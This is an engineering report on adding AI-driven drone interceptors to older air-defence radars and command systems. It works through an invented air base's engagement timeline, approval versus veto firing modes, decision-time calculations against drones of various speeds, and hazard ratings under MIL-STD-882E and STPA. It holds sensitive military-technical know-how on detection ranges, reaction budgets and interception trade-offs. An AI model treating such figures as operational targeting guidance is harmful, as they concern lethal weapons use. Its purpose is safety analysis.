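# Adding AI-driven interceptors to existing air defences: integration risk and safety engineering

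## What is being connected and what can go wrong

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that threaten a place and stopping them before they arrive. For decades engineers designed its radars, displays and weapons for crewed aircraft and large missiles, and this equipment is poorly suited to small drones. Schmidt and Pronk (2021), in *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, a chapter from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, point out that every air-defence sensor works within an expected range of target size, speed, height and agility. The smaller the drone, the closer it must come before a radar can track it reliably.

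Air bases, airports and other fixed sites are adding interceptors, which are small aircraft or missiles that stop an incoming drone or missile by collision, capture or explosion. Many of the new ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise and follow the target. Interceptors receive orders through a command system, which is the software, displays and links that combine sensor data and pass engagement orders to weapons. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from the order to fire until a hit, miss or abort. At many sites, the command system and the radars that feed it are years older than the interceptor and were designed for other weapons.

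The worked example is an invented air base near a civil airport, called the example base. Its owners bought the radar and command system years ago to direct missiles against aircraft, and are now connecting AI-driven interceptors to both.

### One engagement, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone approaches the example base at night. A ground radar picks up a faint echo, called a detection. A single echo could also come from a bird or a road vehicle. Tracking software links successive echoes into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. The tracks shared by everyone defending the site make up the air picture.

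The next step is classification, which means working out what kind of object is being tracked. A camera turns towards the track and image software labels the object a fixed-wing drone. Identification means working out whose it is. The command system compares the track with flight plans and permitted routes, and sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since hobby drones and aircraft with broken transponders don't reply either. Schmidt and Pronk single out identification as a problem in peacetime because so many private drones now fly.

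The command system then ranks the tracks by threat and proposes a weapon. An operator gives the order to fire, though at some sites software may give it under conditions that a commander has set in advance. The launcher releases the interceptor, which steers towards positions sent by the ground equipment until its own sensor takes over near the target. The operator can still safely call it off during part of the flight, known as the abort window. Finally, operators use sensor data to assess whether the target is still a threat, and decide whether to fire again and whether to warn anyone in its path.

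All eight steps must fit into the time budget, the seconds between detection and the last useful interception. Schmidt and Pronk describe a six-step military version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It covers the same process but puts identification under "fix" and both launch and interception under "engage". The longer list suits safety work better because different equipment performs the separate steps. For example, an interceptor's camera can correctly classify an object as a small propeller aircraft without showing who owns it.

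Assessment is easy to treat as an afterthought. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026), a report on a NATO trial in Latvia, includes a thermal-camera image of a target that stood in for a Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone that flies into what it is meant to destroy. The target was still descending in a long glide after the interception.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Automation at such a site comes in two kinds. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote, such as raising the alarm if a track enters a given zone above a given speed without an IFF reply. Learned AI gets its behaviour from training. Engineers feed a model many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, without writing down what a drone looks like.

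An engineer can read a rule and work out why it produced an alarm, but a learned model mostly has to be judged by its results. Its specification therefore tends to be a rate, such as correctly labelling 98 of every 100 images from a stated collection. That rate is informative about conditions that resemble the collection, but much less so about conditions it left out, such as fog or another type of aircraft.

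The table gives a typical division of work. At some sites, a learned model also helps with detection or threat ranking.

| Step | Part that performs it | Usual kind of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar, cameras, radio receivers | Rule-based signal processing |
| Track | Radar or command system | Rule-based estimation |
| Classify | Image or radar software | Learned AI |
| Identify | Command system and operator | Rules, plus human judgement |
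| Decide | Operator, with the command system's proposal | Rules, plus human judgement |
| Launch | Launcher and its control software | Rule-based |
| Intercept | Interceptor | Rule-based steering, learned recognition of the target |
| Assess | Ground sensors, interceptor's camera, operator | Mostly human judgement |

Manufacturers tend to call a whole product "AI", which hides the division between the learned part and the other parts. It is usually more useful to ask which step the learned part performs and what the other parts do with its output.

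### What sites are adding

An interceptor that receives most of its target data over a link from the rest of the site can manage with a simple sensor, and so be smaller and cheaper. Donaldson, in *Uncrewed interceptors need a system of systems*, compares this with British air defence in 1940, when radar stations and control rooms guided the fighters by telephone and radio, and aircraft designers could concentrate on speed, climb and firepower. Donaldson's argument is about cost and complexity, but the design also creates a safety problem, because a simple interceptor has little means of checking whether the data it receives are right.

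On 11 January 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the US military's work against small drones, announced an order for two DroneHunter F700 interceptors to protect sites in the United States. It expected delivery in April, according to its notice, *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase* (Scher, 2026). DroneHunter uses AI and radar to detect and track small, low-flying drones, then catches them in a tethered net and tows them away. A spokesperson declined to tell Janes where the two systems would go.

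An order to a DroneHunter interceptor can pass through two command systems. *Fortem Technologies qualifies DroneHunter with FAAD C2* (Cowan) describes soldiers working in FAAD C2, which the US Army had earlier chosen as its standard command system against small drones. FAAD C2 passes their commands to SkyDome, a system from DroneHunter's maker, Fortem Technologies, and SkyDome relays them to the aircraft. Soldiers can also use FAAD C2 to order an abort. According to Janes (2020), a ground radar cues SkyDome, which directs the launch and keeps updating the target's position, and the interceptor then searches for the target with its own radar.

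In March 2026 the task force moved to replace the top layer, selecting Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, as a common command system for counter-drone work. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, gives the official reason: equipment from different services and agencies had not worked together well enough. Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026) reported that Lattice would be the common platform for any system that agencies buy through the government's counter-drone marketplace. Anduril claims, in an announcement reprinted in COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, that Lattice joins old and new sensors and weapons and allows detection, tracking, classification and engagement "in seconds".

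The old software will not be replaced all at once, and some sites will presumably run a mixture of old and new for a while. Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition*, on a related Army contract, reported that officials wanted to insert the new software into the existing architecture and avoid a single switch-over. By September 2026 Lattice was the standard at a US exercise in Arizona that included drone-on-drone interceptors. According to Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, at least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into it. One test official described the aim as "plug-and-play". A common format removes a lot of translation work and ensures that a message arrives in readable form, but it does not ensure that the equipment at both ends treats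 the message in the same way.

Europe's best-documented example is at an earlier stage. On 11 June 2026 Airbus (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Alta Ares, a company that makes counter-drone systems and on-board AI. Under the memorandum, which does not include any deliveries, the two firms plan to connect Alta Ares's interceptors and its Pixel Lock software to Fortion IBMS, an Airbus command system. Army Recognition's *Europe Strengthens Counter-Drone Defenses With Airbus-Alta Ares AI Interceptors After Ukraine Lessons* (2026) describes how the work is divided. The Airbus software merges sensor data, supports the friend-or-hostile decision, evaluates threats and helps to select a weapon. Pixel Lock detects and follows the target, either to help a human pilot or to guide the interceptor automatically.

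The performance figures come from the makers and should be read with caution. Alta Ares lists a top speed of 670 km/h for Black Bird, the faster of its two interceptors, but the highest speed the company reported from a demonstration in Estonia in February 2026 was 450 km/h. A planner who relied on the listed speed would expect the interceptor to reach its target sooner than anyone has shown it can. Army Recognition also cautions that safety certification, rules of engagement and airspace procedures are still to come.

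The boldest claim about automation comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which said in *Next-generation interceptors* that a Ukrainian developer had automated 95% of the interception cycle and tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* names the developer as MaXon Systems and says the system draws on the country's radar network. The article attributes the news to a 22 May 2026 report from Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster.

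The ministry's 95% figure covers the process from launch to the destruction of the target. An operator watches the tracks, selects one and gives the command before the software guides the interceptor, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. The figure therefore does not mean that software makes 95% of the judgements about what to attack. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, giving the same figure for the same span. Neither he nor the ministry explains whether the 95% refers to steps, seconds or operator actions.

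Command systems are now starting to use AI as well. In October, *Denmark Orders AI-Based Command and Control System to Counter Drones* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported one such order. Later that month, *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026) described a product from the German company Helsing that controls interceptors independently. If a site buys both AI command systems and AI-driven interceptors, the output of one learned model may become the input of another.

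### Approval and veto

In approval mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in veto mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when the operator is overloaded or looking at the wrong screen. A system in approval mode then holds fire and may let a real attacker through, whereas one in veto mode fires whatever the target is.

The ministry describes the Ukrainian system as working in approval mode. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator can also cancel the attack "at any moment", but this can hardly be true in the last second before impact, when no person could react in time.

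The mode may be a setting rather than a fixed property of the machine, as with DroneHunter. A Fortem representative told Defense Daily that the company had designed it to be fully autonomous, although a person currently had to authorise it to fire. Fortem Technologies now advertises launch either "autonomously or via centralized permission", with a "human on the loop" who can take manual control at the push of a button. A site could therefore switch modes without changing the hardware, and its risks would change the same day. US policy on autonomous weapons bears on the choice of mode, as does whether the operator has time to take control.

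### Hazards and the five harms

A hazard is a system state that can lead to death, injury or damage under some conditions. An interceptor in flight with a dead abort link is a hazard even on a night when its target is a real attacker and everything ends well. Engineers look for hazards because they can often remove a dangerous state, whereas they have little control over who happens to be flying past. At a site like the example base, five harms matter:

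1. The defence engages a friendly or civil aircraft. Where the victim belongs to one's own or allied forces, this is friendly fire.
2. An interceptor launches when nobody intended it to, for instance during maintenance or a training session on live equipment.
3. Debris falls on people or property. It may come from the target, the interceptor or both, and the target's explosive may still be intact.
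4. The defence disrupts other systems, for example when its radio transmissions interfere with airport equipment or an interceptor strays into the approach path and closes the runway.
5. The defence fails to stop a real attack, because it fires late, misses or never fires.

Unlike the other items, an unintended launch may hurt nobody, for example if the interceptor lands in an empty field. It is included because it immediately endangers everyone nearby and because its causes differ from those of a deliberate shot at the wrong target.

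Measures to reduce the danger from debris can create new requirements. For heavier drones, Fortem sells a net with a parachute that lowers the target slowly and, the company says, leaves ample time to evacuate the area underneath. That time helps only if someone on the ground knows where the drone will land and has the authority to clear the area.

The last harm on the list limits how far the others can be reduced, because most measures against wrong engagements, such as a second camera check before launch, use up seconds or reject some real attackers. Misses are already common enough to matter. Fortem says that 15% of target drones evade DroneHunter's first shot, but it gives no test conditions.

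### How two sound parts make an unsafe whole

Suppose the example base's command system is specified to deliver an order to a weapon within three seconds. This limit caused no trouble with the old missiles. The new interceptor's software discards any order more than two seconds old, so that it never acts on an outdated one. Both requirements are reasonable, and both products pass their tests.

One night the operator launches at a track, realises that it is a rescue helicopter and presses abort. The network is busy, so the order takes two and a half seconds to arrive, which is within the command system's specification. The interceptor's software, in line with its own specification, discards the order as stale. The interceptor keeps flying towards the helicopter while the operator's screen shows "abort sent".

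No component broke, and neither manufacturer's tests would have revealed the problem, because each tested against its own document. The danger comes from two numbers that two teams chose separately, and it becomes visible only when someone compares them. Once noticed, it is easy to fix. The teams agree on one time limit, and the screen reports an abort only after the interceptor has confirmed it. The DroneHunter arrangement that Cowan describes has a second command system in the middle, with its own delays and rules about which orders to pass on, so an integration team there would have more such pairs of numbers to check.

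## Working out how much time there is to decide

A three-second delay in getting an order to an interceptor matters a lot if the whole engagement lasts half a minute, but hardly matters if it lasts ten minutes. Engineers therefore begin by working out the total time available and subtracting the time the equipment needs. The time left for the operator limits the checks they can make before firing.

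### The calculation for one drone

For a single drone flying straight towards the site, the calculation is:

Decision time = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ target speed − equipment time − interceptor flight time

The detection distance is how far away the drone is when a sensor first picks it up. The interception distance is the shortest acceptable distance from the base at which to stop it, given that debris will carry on towards the runway and buildings. Equipment time covers tracking, classification, data links and launch.

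All the figures for the example base are illustrative. Its radar detects the drone at 5 km, and its defenders want to stop it 1 km away. The interceptors fly at 80 m/s, so they need 12.5 s to cover that kilometre. The equipment takes 28 s: 7 s to form a reliable track, 10 s to turn a camera and classify the object, 3 s for data links and 8 s to launch.

A drone flying at 50 m/s (180 km/h) covers the 4 km between detection and interception in 80 s. The equipment and the interceptor take 40.5 s of that between them (28 s + 12.5 s), which leaves 39.5 s to decide. A drone flying at 150 m/s (540 km/h) covers the same distance in 26.7 s, which is 13.8 s less than the equipment and the interceptor take, so there is no time to decide.

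A negative result means that the interceptor arrives too late even if the operator gives the order instantly, so removing the operator would not help. In the debate about automatic firing, a policy paper from the Mitchell Institute (2026), a US air-power think tank, suggests that mass attacks may require fully autonomous defences, and notes that the US Navy's Aegis system often acts too fast for an operator to take part. Suppose an operator at the example base needs at least 12 s. Removing the operator would turn a failed interception into a successful one only against drones flying at between about 274 and 356 km/h. Below that range the operator has enough time, and above it the equipment is too slow even without an operator.

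Engineers work backwards to find the detection range that gives the operator 12 s to decide against the faster drone. The decision, the equipment and the interceptor's flight together take 52.5 s, and the drone covers 7.9 km in that time. With the last kilometre added, the base needs to detect the drone at about 8.9 km.

Tripling the drone's speed removed far more than two-thirds of the decision time because the equipment did not get any faster. The same may be true for Ukraine's mobile fire groups, the crews who shoot at drones from vehicles. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Drone speeds have not risen tenfold, so tasks that take a fixed time probably account for part of the loss. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones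 outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a crew near Kyiv watching a red marker cross a tablet moments before the drone was out of reach.

The 39.5 s figure also depends on the first shot hitting. Ukraine's General Staff says the country intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones, and 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*). Those figures include interceptions by fighter jets, so they don't give a hit rate for interceptors, but they are a good reason to plan for misses.

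Suppose the example base wants time for a second shot at the slower drone. After a miss, it needs 5 s to notice, 3 s to send a new order, 8 s to launch and 12.5 s of flight. The drone covers about 1.4 km in that time, so the first attempt must happen 2.4 km out, and the first interceptor needs 30 s to get there. This cuts the decision time for the first shot from 39.5 s to about −7 s. With these inputs, the base does not have time for both a considered decision and a second shot. It could launch two interceptors together, but it would then have to call off both if the target turned out to be friendly.

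### How realistic the inputs are

The slower drone flies at nearly the same speed as the early Shaheds, which flew at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). The same article reports a lawmaker's view that Russia's newest jet-powered drone may reach 1,000 km/h. *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the Geran-4's cruising speed at 350–500 km/h, depending on altitude, fuel and warhead. The faster drone in the example therefore flies slightly faster than the Geran-4's top cruising speed.

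| Drone | Published speed | Decision time at the example base |
|---|---|---|
| Early Shahed (Mukhina) | 185 km/h | 37 s |
| Shahed-class (Mitchell Institute) | 250 km/h | 17 s |
| Geran-4, slow cruise (RUSI) | 350 km/h | 0.6 s |
| Geran-4, fast cruise (RUSI) | 500 km/h | −12 s |
| Newest jet-powered drone (Mukhina) | up to 1,000 km/h | −26 s |

Manufacturers are responding with faster interceptors. *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones* (Bryan-Low, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company SkyFall has raised its interceptor's top speed from 310 to 370 km/h. At the example base, an interceptor flying at 370 km/h would save less than 3 s over the kilometre. Even if the interceptor arrived instantly, the time left to decide against the 150 m/s drone would be −1.3 s, because the other steps alone take longer than the drone takes to arrive.

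The detection distance is harder to estimate because it depends on the drone as well as the radar. The Mitchell Institute reproduces a diagram that gives close-in air-base defences a range of 3–5 miles (roughly 5–8 km). The example base's 5 km is at the short end of that range, and the 8.9 km it needs against the faster drone exceeds it.

For small quadcopters, even 5 km may be very optimistic. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) cites tests by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which standard airport surveillance radar could not reliably track them beyond 500 m. A quadcopter first detected at that distance is already inside the example base's 1 km line. Even if the base accepted interception at 100 m, a quadcopter flying at only 50 km/h would leave about −0.5 s to decide. A slow drone can leave less time than a fast one if the radar detects it late.

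Work on collision avoidance shows the same trade-off between size and speed. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, and calculates the longest possible reaction time in a head-on approach. The system can reliably see a six-rotor drone at 287 m, which leaves at most 14.35 s to react. It can see a larger, faster aircraft at 525 m, but that leaves at most 13.12 s.

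A planner should therefore repeat the calculation for every type of drone expected at the site, using detection distances measured there, including in bad weather. Equipment times should come from slow runs, since an average understates the delay on nights when the network is busy. The formula assumes that the drone approaches in a straight line at constant speed and that the steps happen one after another. Some steps can overlap, and overlapping them is one of the better ways to recover time.

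### Which checks disappear first

Even 39.5 s is a short time for this decision. *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, Dominicus's summary of a NATO research group's work on small drones, lists fourteen questions relevant to it, including who operates the drone, what it is likely to do if nobody intervenes and what risk an intervention would bring. An operator who divided the time equally would have less than 3 s to answer each question.

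Suppose, again for illustration, that looking through a second sensor takes 6 s, checking with neighbouring units takes 10 s and calling air traffic control takes 15 s. Against the 50 m/s drone, an operator can do all three in turn and have 8.5 s left to weigh the answers. Against a 250 km/h drone, with 17 s available, the call would leave only 2 s, so the operator would drop it first. The other two checks together would leave 1 s, so in practice the operator would also drop the check with neighbouring units. With 12 s available, there is still time to use the second sensor, but with less than 6 s there is no time for any of the three checks.

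The slow checks take time largely because they involve people outside the control room, who often have the most important information. Air traffic control may know that a pilot reported a broken transponder two minutes ago, and a neighbouring unit knows whether it has just launched a drone. When the base has less time to decide, it still has the camera's evidence of what the object is, but it loses the evidence of whose it is. The risk of hitting a friendly or civil aircraft therefore probably rises faster than the lost seconds alone would suggest.

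The operator also has a shorter track to judge from. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) describes a similar problem, comparing a defence that fires 45 s after a missile's launch with one that takes another 30 s to decide. The first has very little information about the missile's type or destination. By the time the second fires, it has tracked the missile for about 70 km but has fewer places left to intercept it. At the example base, a light aircraft turning onto its final approach and a drone turning towards the hangars can look much the same for the first few seconds.

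The abort window lasts longer than these checks because it depends on the interceptor's flight time. Delivering the abort order can take up to 3 s of the 12.5 s flight, so the operator can count on at most 9.5 s to notice a mistake and act. Intercepting at 500 m instead of 1 km adds 9.6 s to the time budget for the 150 m/s drone, but the budget is still negative. It also halves the flight, which leaves the operator about 3 s to abort, and brings the debris nearer to the base.

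### Ways of recovering time

The table shows how much decision time five measures would add at the example base, assuming that better links take 1 s instead of 3 s, that automated preparation cuts classification from 10 s to 5 s and launch from 8 s to 3 s, and that an operator without delegated authority would spend 20 s phoning a commander.

| Measure | Gain against 50 m/s drone | Gain against 150 m/s drone |
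|---|---|---|
| Detection at 8.9 km | 78 s | 26 s |
| Faster links | 2 s | 2 s |
| Automated preparation | 10 s | 10 s |
| Authority delegated in advance | 20 s of the 39.5 s freed for other checks | None, as there is no decision time to free |
| Physical protection | None, but a miss does less harm | None, but a miss does less harm |

Placing sensors further out is the only measure here that, on its own, gives enough time to decide in the faster case. The Mitchell Institute says that 30 minutes of warning might allow a coordinated defence, while 3 minutes might barely be enough to take cover. It reports that Ukraine has placed sensors hundreds of miles beyond its air bases, giving fighters and interceptors time to reach incoming drones. A base near a coast or border may have nowhere to put such a network. Distant sensors also don't help much if a drone takes off between them and the base,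 which Schmidt and Pronk expect smaller drones to do because of their short range.

Distant sensors also add work. A circle with a radius of 8.9 km has about three times the area of one with a radius of 5 km, so the base will detect more birds, hobby drones and, near an airport, civil flights, and someone could mistake any of these for an attacker. The extra sensors also need guarding, maintenance and links. Airborne sensors can see over hills and buildings that block a ground radar's view, but the Mitchell Institute acknowledges that they are in very short supply.

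Faster links and processing usually save little time, and some of the saving may come from skipping checks. *Early UAV Detection Using 5G NR LEO Downlinks for Passive ISAC* (2026) describes a method for detecting drones from the signals that communications satellites send to the ground. Its fastest version cut the mean time to an alert from 1.57 s to 1.00 s, with the same share of correct final detections as an exhaustive search. That saving is only 2% of the example base's 28 s. The method's first estimate was wrong in 51 of 2,048 attempts, and later checks corrected all but one. A base that acted on the first estimate to save time would also act on those errors. Sending radar data straight to the interceptor creates a similar problem, because it bypasses the command system that compares tracks with flight plans.

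With automated preparation, software does everything up to the firing decision and then waits. It points the camera, starts the classification, looks up flight plans and powers up the launcher while the operator is still reading the track. This could save plenty of time in the systems Dominicus describes, where one person watches the radar, a second takes over each contact with a camera and often a third operates the weapon. At the example base, the 10 s saved would reduce the detection distance needed for the 150 m/s drone from 8.9 km to 7.4 km.

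The added risk is that the launcher is ready to fire more often. If it powers up for every flock of birds, fewer safeguards remain to stop a software fault or a mistaken button press from launching an interceptor. Engineers can keep the final release on a separate circuit and make the launcher stand down automatically when the track disappears. An operator who sees a finished recommendation beside a launcher marked "ready" may also start to treat approval as a formality, which is harder to prevent.

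Delegating authority in advance lets the operator fire without phoning anyone, under conditions that a commander has already set. Schmidt and Pronk regard such delegation as essential. However, the commander has to foresee the situation, and a rule written in advance may not allow for an air ambulance that changes course.

The Mitchell Institute proposes labelling each track to show whether the aircraft has people on board. It argues that a decision-maker who knew a fast inbound object was uncrewed could engage it before identification was complete, without fear of killing a friendly crew. The label would be useful, but it would protect people less near a civil airport, where debris can kill people on the ground and the label itself might be wrong. It also doesn't separate friendly drones from hostile ones. Both were in the air at once during the fatal attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in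 Jordan. According to the Mitchell Institute, the return of a friendly drone had distracted the soldiers on duty, who did not recognise the attacking drone's radar tracks as a threat.

Physical protection makes it safer to hold fire, although it adds no time to decide. If the aircraft are under shelters and netting, an operator who is unsure about a track can wait with less risk to them. The European Commission's handbook *Protection against unmanned aircraft systems* (2023) gives guidance on hardening buildings and sites in this way. Netting is cheap, and the Mitchell Institute thinks it has little effect on flying operations, although the example base would still have to keep it clear of taxiways and fire engines. The main risk is false confidence, because a net that stops a quadcopter may not stop a Shahed with a 100-pound warhead, and shelters don't protect a passenger aircraft on approach.

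Warnings belong with physical protection because people need time to reach a shelter. At Tower 22, three soldiers died and 70 people were injured, and the Mitchell Institute believes even a couple of minutes' warning could have made a difference. The 150 m/s drone reaches the example base 33 s after detection. If a siren sounds as soon as the radar has a reliable track, people have 26 s to take cover. The siren doesn't have to wait for identification, since a false alarm does far less harm than a wrong shot. However, people will ignore the siren if it sounds too often.

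### Whether automation gives operators more time

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat want a person, assisted by AI, to keep the authority to identify a track, and software to choose and carry out the response. They argue that this would shorten engagements and free the operator to look for threats and manage the airspace. They also expect the system to engage several targets at the same time. They rely on reasoning and do not report any measurements of operators' time.

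At the example base, automated preparation saves 10 s, which raises the decision time for the 50 m/s drone from 39.5 s to 49.5 s. If the base reserves those 10 s for judgement, the operator can take a second look at the camera or talk longer with air traffic control.

The base could also use the 10 s to engage later. It might save money on radar by accepting detection at 4.5 km, or reduce false alarms by ignoring tracks until they come that close. Either choice puts the operator back at 39.5 s. If the base instead asks the same operator to handle two drones that arrive together, the operator has about 25 s for each, less than before the automation. An increase in drone speed from 180 to 206 km/h would also use up the whole saving, without any decision by the base.

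Moving human judgement earlier means the operator has to confirm a track as hostile soon after detection, when the drone is far away, the image is poor and the track is short. If software handles everything afterwards, nobody is responsible for noticing that a later, better image contradicts the first. For the arrangement to be safe, the operator would need to be able to withdraw the identification until the abort window closes, and would need some of the saved time to do so.

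The claim therefore holds only if someone reserves the saved seconds for the operator's decision. The example base could do this by requiring 12 s of decision time, counted from when the operator has the track, the image and the flight-plan check on screen. Its engineers would then repeat the calculation whenever the equipment or the expected drones change. For drones that leave less than 12 s, the base would decide beforehand whether to rely on shelters and sirens or to let the system fire without a considered human decision.

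## Finding the hazards of the combined system

The interceptor discarded the abort order because two time limits did not match. A command system and an interceptor share a great many such settings, and engineers will not compare them all without a systematic approach. They need to decide which software to check most closely and to search for dangerous combinations. For US military equipment, the standard MIL-STD-882E covers the first. For the second, this section uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the commands and feedback between parts of a system.

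### Rating a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is still in force in amended form. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, still cites the standard in its May rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). According to DeLuca and Vega's Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the amendment dealt with harm to civilians. They reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was also considering non-government alternatives. If the Pentagon keeps the standard, the Air Force will prepare 882F, with 882G to follow.

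Engineers first rate how bad a mishap could be. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" starts at one lost working day or $100,000, and anything smaller is "negligible". They then estimate how likely the mishap is and read the risk level from a matrix:

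| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Shooting down a crewed aircraft is catastrophic, so only the first column applies to that mishap. Even if engineers make it improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million, the risk is still Medium. Only eliminating the hazard lowers the risk further, and training and warnings don't count as elimination.

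The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should eliminate the hazard through design if they can. If they can't, they should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then warnings, with procedures and training as the last resort. For catastrophic and critical mishaps, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. The ranking is fairly general. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes using ISO 26262 alongside the military standard, criticises the latter for doing little to define the measures that suit each level of risk.

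The operator's approval is a human safeguard. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a major safeguard depends on a person, its engineers may not rate the mishap's probability lower than level C. In the standard's matrix, a fatal mishap at level C is a High risk, the top level. A base that followed this rule could not bring the risk of shooting down an airliner below High just by requiring an operator to approve every shot.

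### One function in two modes

The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out historical data as a basis for it. Engineers instead rate software by combining the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has. This gives an index from 1 to 5 that sets the minimum amount of checking.

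| Software control category | What the software does | Index if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 |
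| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over anything hazardous and supplies no safety information | 5 |

Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, index 3 requires neither the code nor the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety testing.

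The release function at the example base is the software that turns a decision to engage into a launch order. A wrong launch order could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic in both modes.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Control category | 3, if the operator has independent information and time to use it | 2 if an independent safeguard can stop the launch in time, otherwise 1 |
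| Index | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis required | Requirements, architecture and design | The same, plus code |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | Serious | High |

Whether the condition on approval mode is met depends on how much time the operator has. Against a 180 km/h drone, the operator has 39.5 s, enough to check a second sensor, a neighbouring unit and air traffic control. If a drone leaves less than 6 s, the operator can check only the command system's screen, so the approval depends on the same software that proposed the shot. A strict assessor would then put the release function in category 2 or even 1, although a person still presses the button.

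Some interceptors can be switched between approval mode and veto mode by changing a setting. If the base buys one for use in approval mode and checks its software to index 2, it should do the extra checks veto mode requires before switching. It could do those checks at the start, or lock the interceptor in approval mode.

For a mishap that could kill, categories 1 and 2 lead to the same index. A system with a veto window of 39 s therefore needs the same software checks as one with a window of half a second, although its operator has a much better chance of stopping a mistake. Code analysis is also of limited use for learned AI, because the code that runs an image model can be short and free of errors even when the model mistakes helicopters for drones. The 2012 edition has no guidance on this.

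Engineers following the standard should also re-evaluate the control categories of older software functions when those functions join a larger combination of systems. The base's command system may have received a lenient rating when it directed missiles against aircraft, but its message-delivery software now determines whether an abort command reaches an interceptor in time.

### How STPA works

The index determines how thoroughly engineers should look for hazards, but it doesn't show where the hazards are. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA to help find them. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) argues that traditional methods concentrate on failures and so have trouble with software errors and complex human decisions.

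The method's manual, *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), illustrates the problem through the case of a US Navy pilot who carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The aircraft's software was designed to choose a better-placed missile in that situation, so it fired a live one. No part of the aircraft had failed, but apparently nobody involved knew about this feature.

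STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the example base, these are four of the five harms described earlier: a wrong engagement, debris, disruption of other systems and an attack that gets through. The fifth, an unintended launch, may hurt nobody, so in STPA it counts as a hazard and not as a loss. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list of hazards short, usually no more than seven to ten, and leaving out the names of components, since naming a part too early makes other causes easy to miss. The base's list has five:

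- An interceptor is heading for an aircraft that is not an attacker.
- An interceptor takes off when nobody intended it to.
- An interceptor or its target is coming down where there are people.
- An interceptor or its radio signals interfere with other users of the airspace.
- An attacking drone comes within 1 km of the base.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The table lists the main parts for the example base.

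| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base commander | Firing rules and choice of mode | Reports of engagements and near misses |
| Operator | Authorise engagement, abort | Track, camera image, identity checks, confirmation that the interceptor has obeyed |
| Command system | Launch, target updates, abort | Launcher status, interceptor position, receipt for each order |
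| Interceptor's software | Steer, break off | View from its own sensor, state of the radio link |
| Maintenance crew | Switch the launcher between test and live | The launcher's actual setting |

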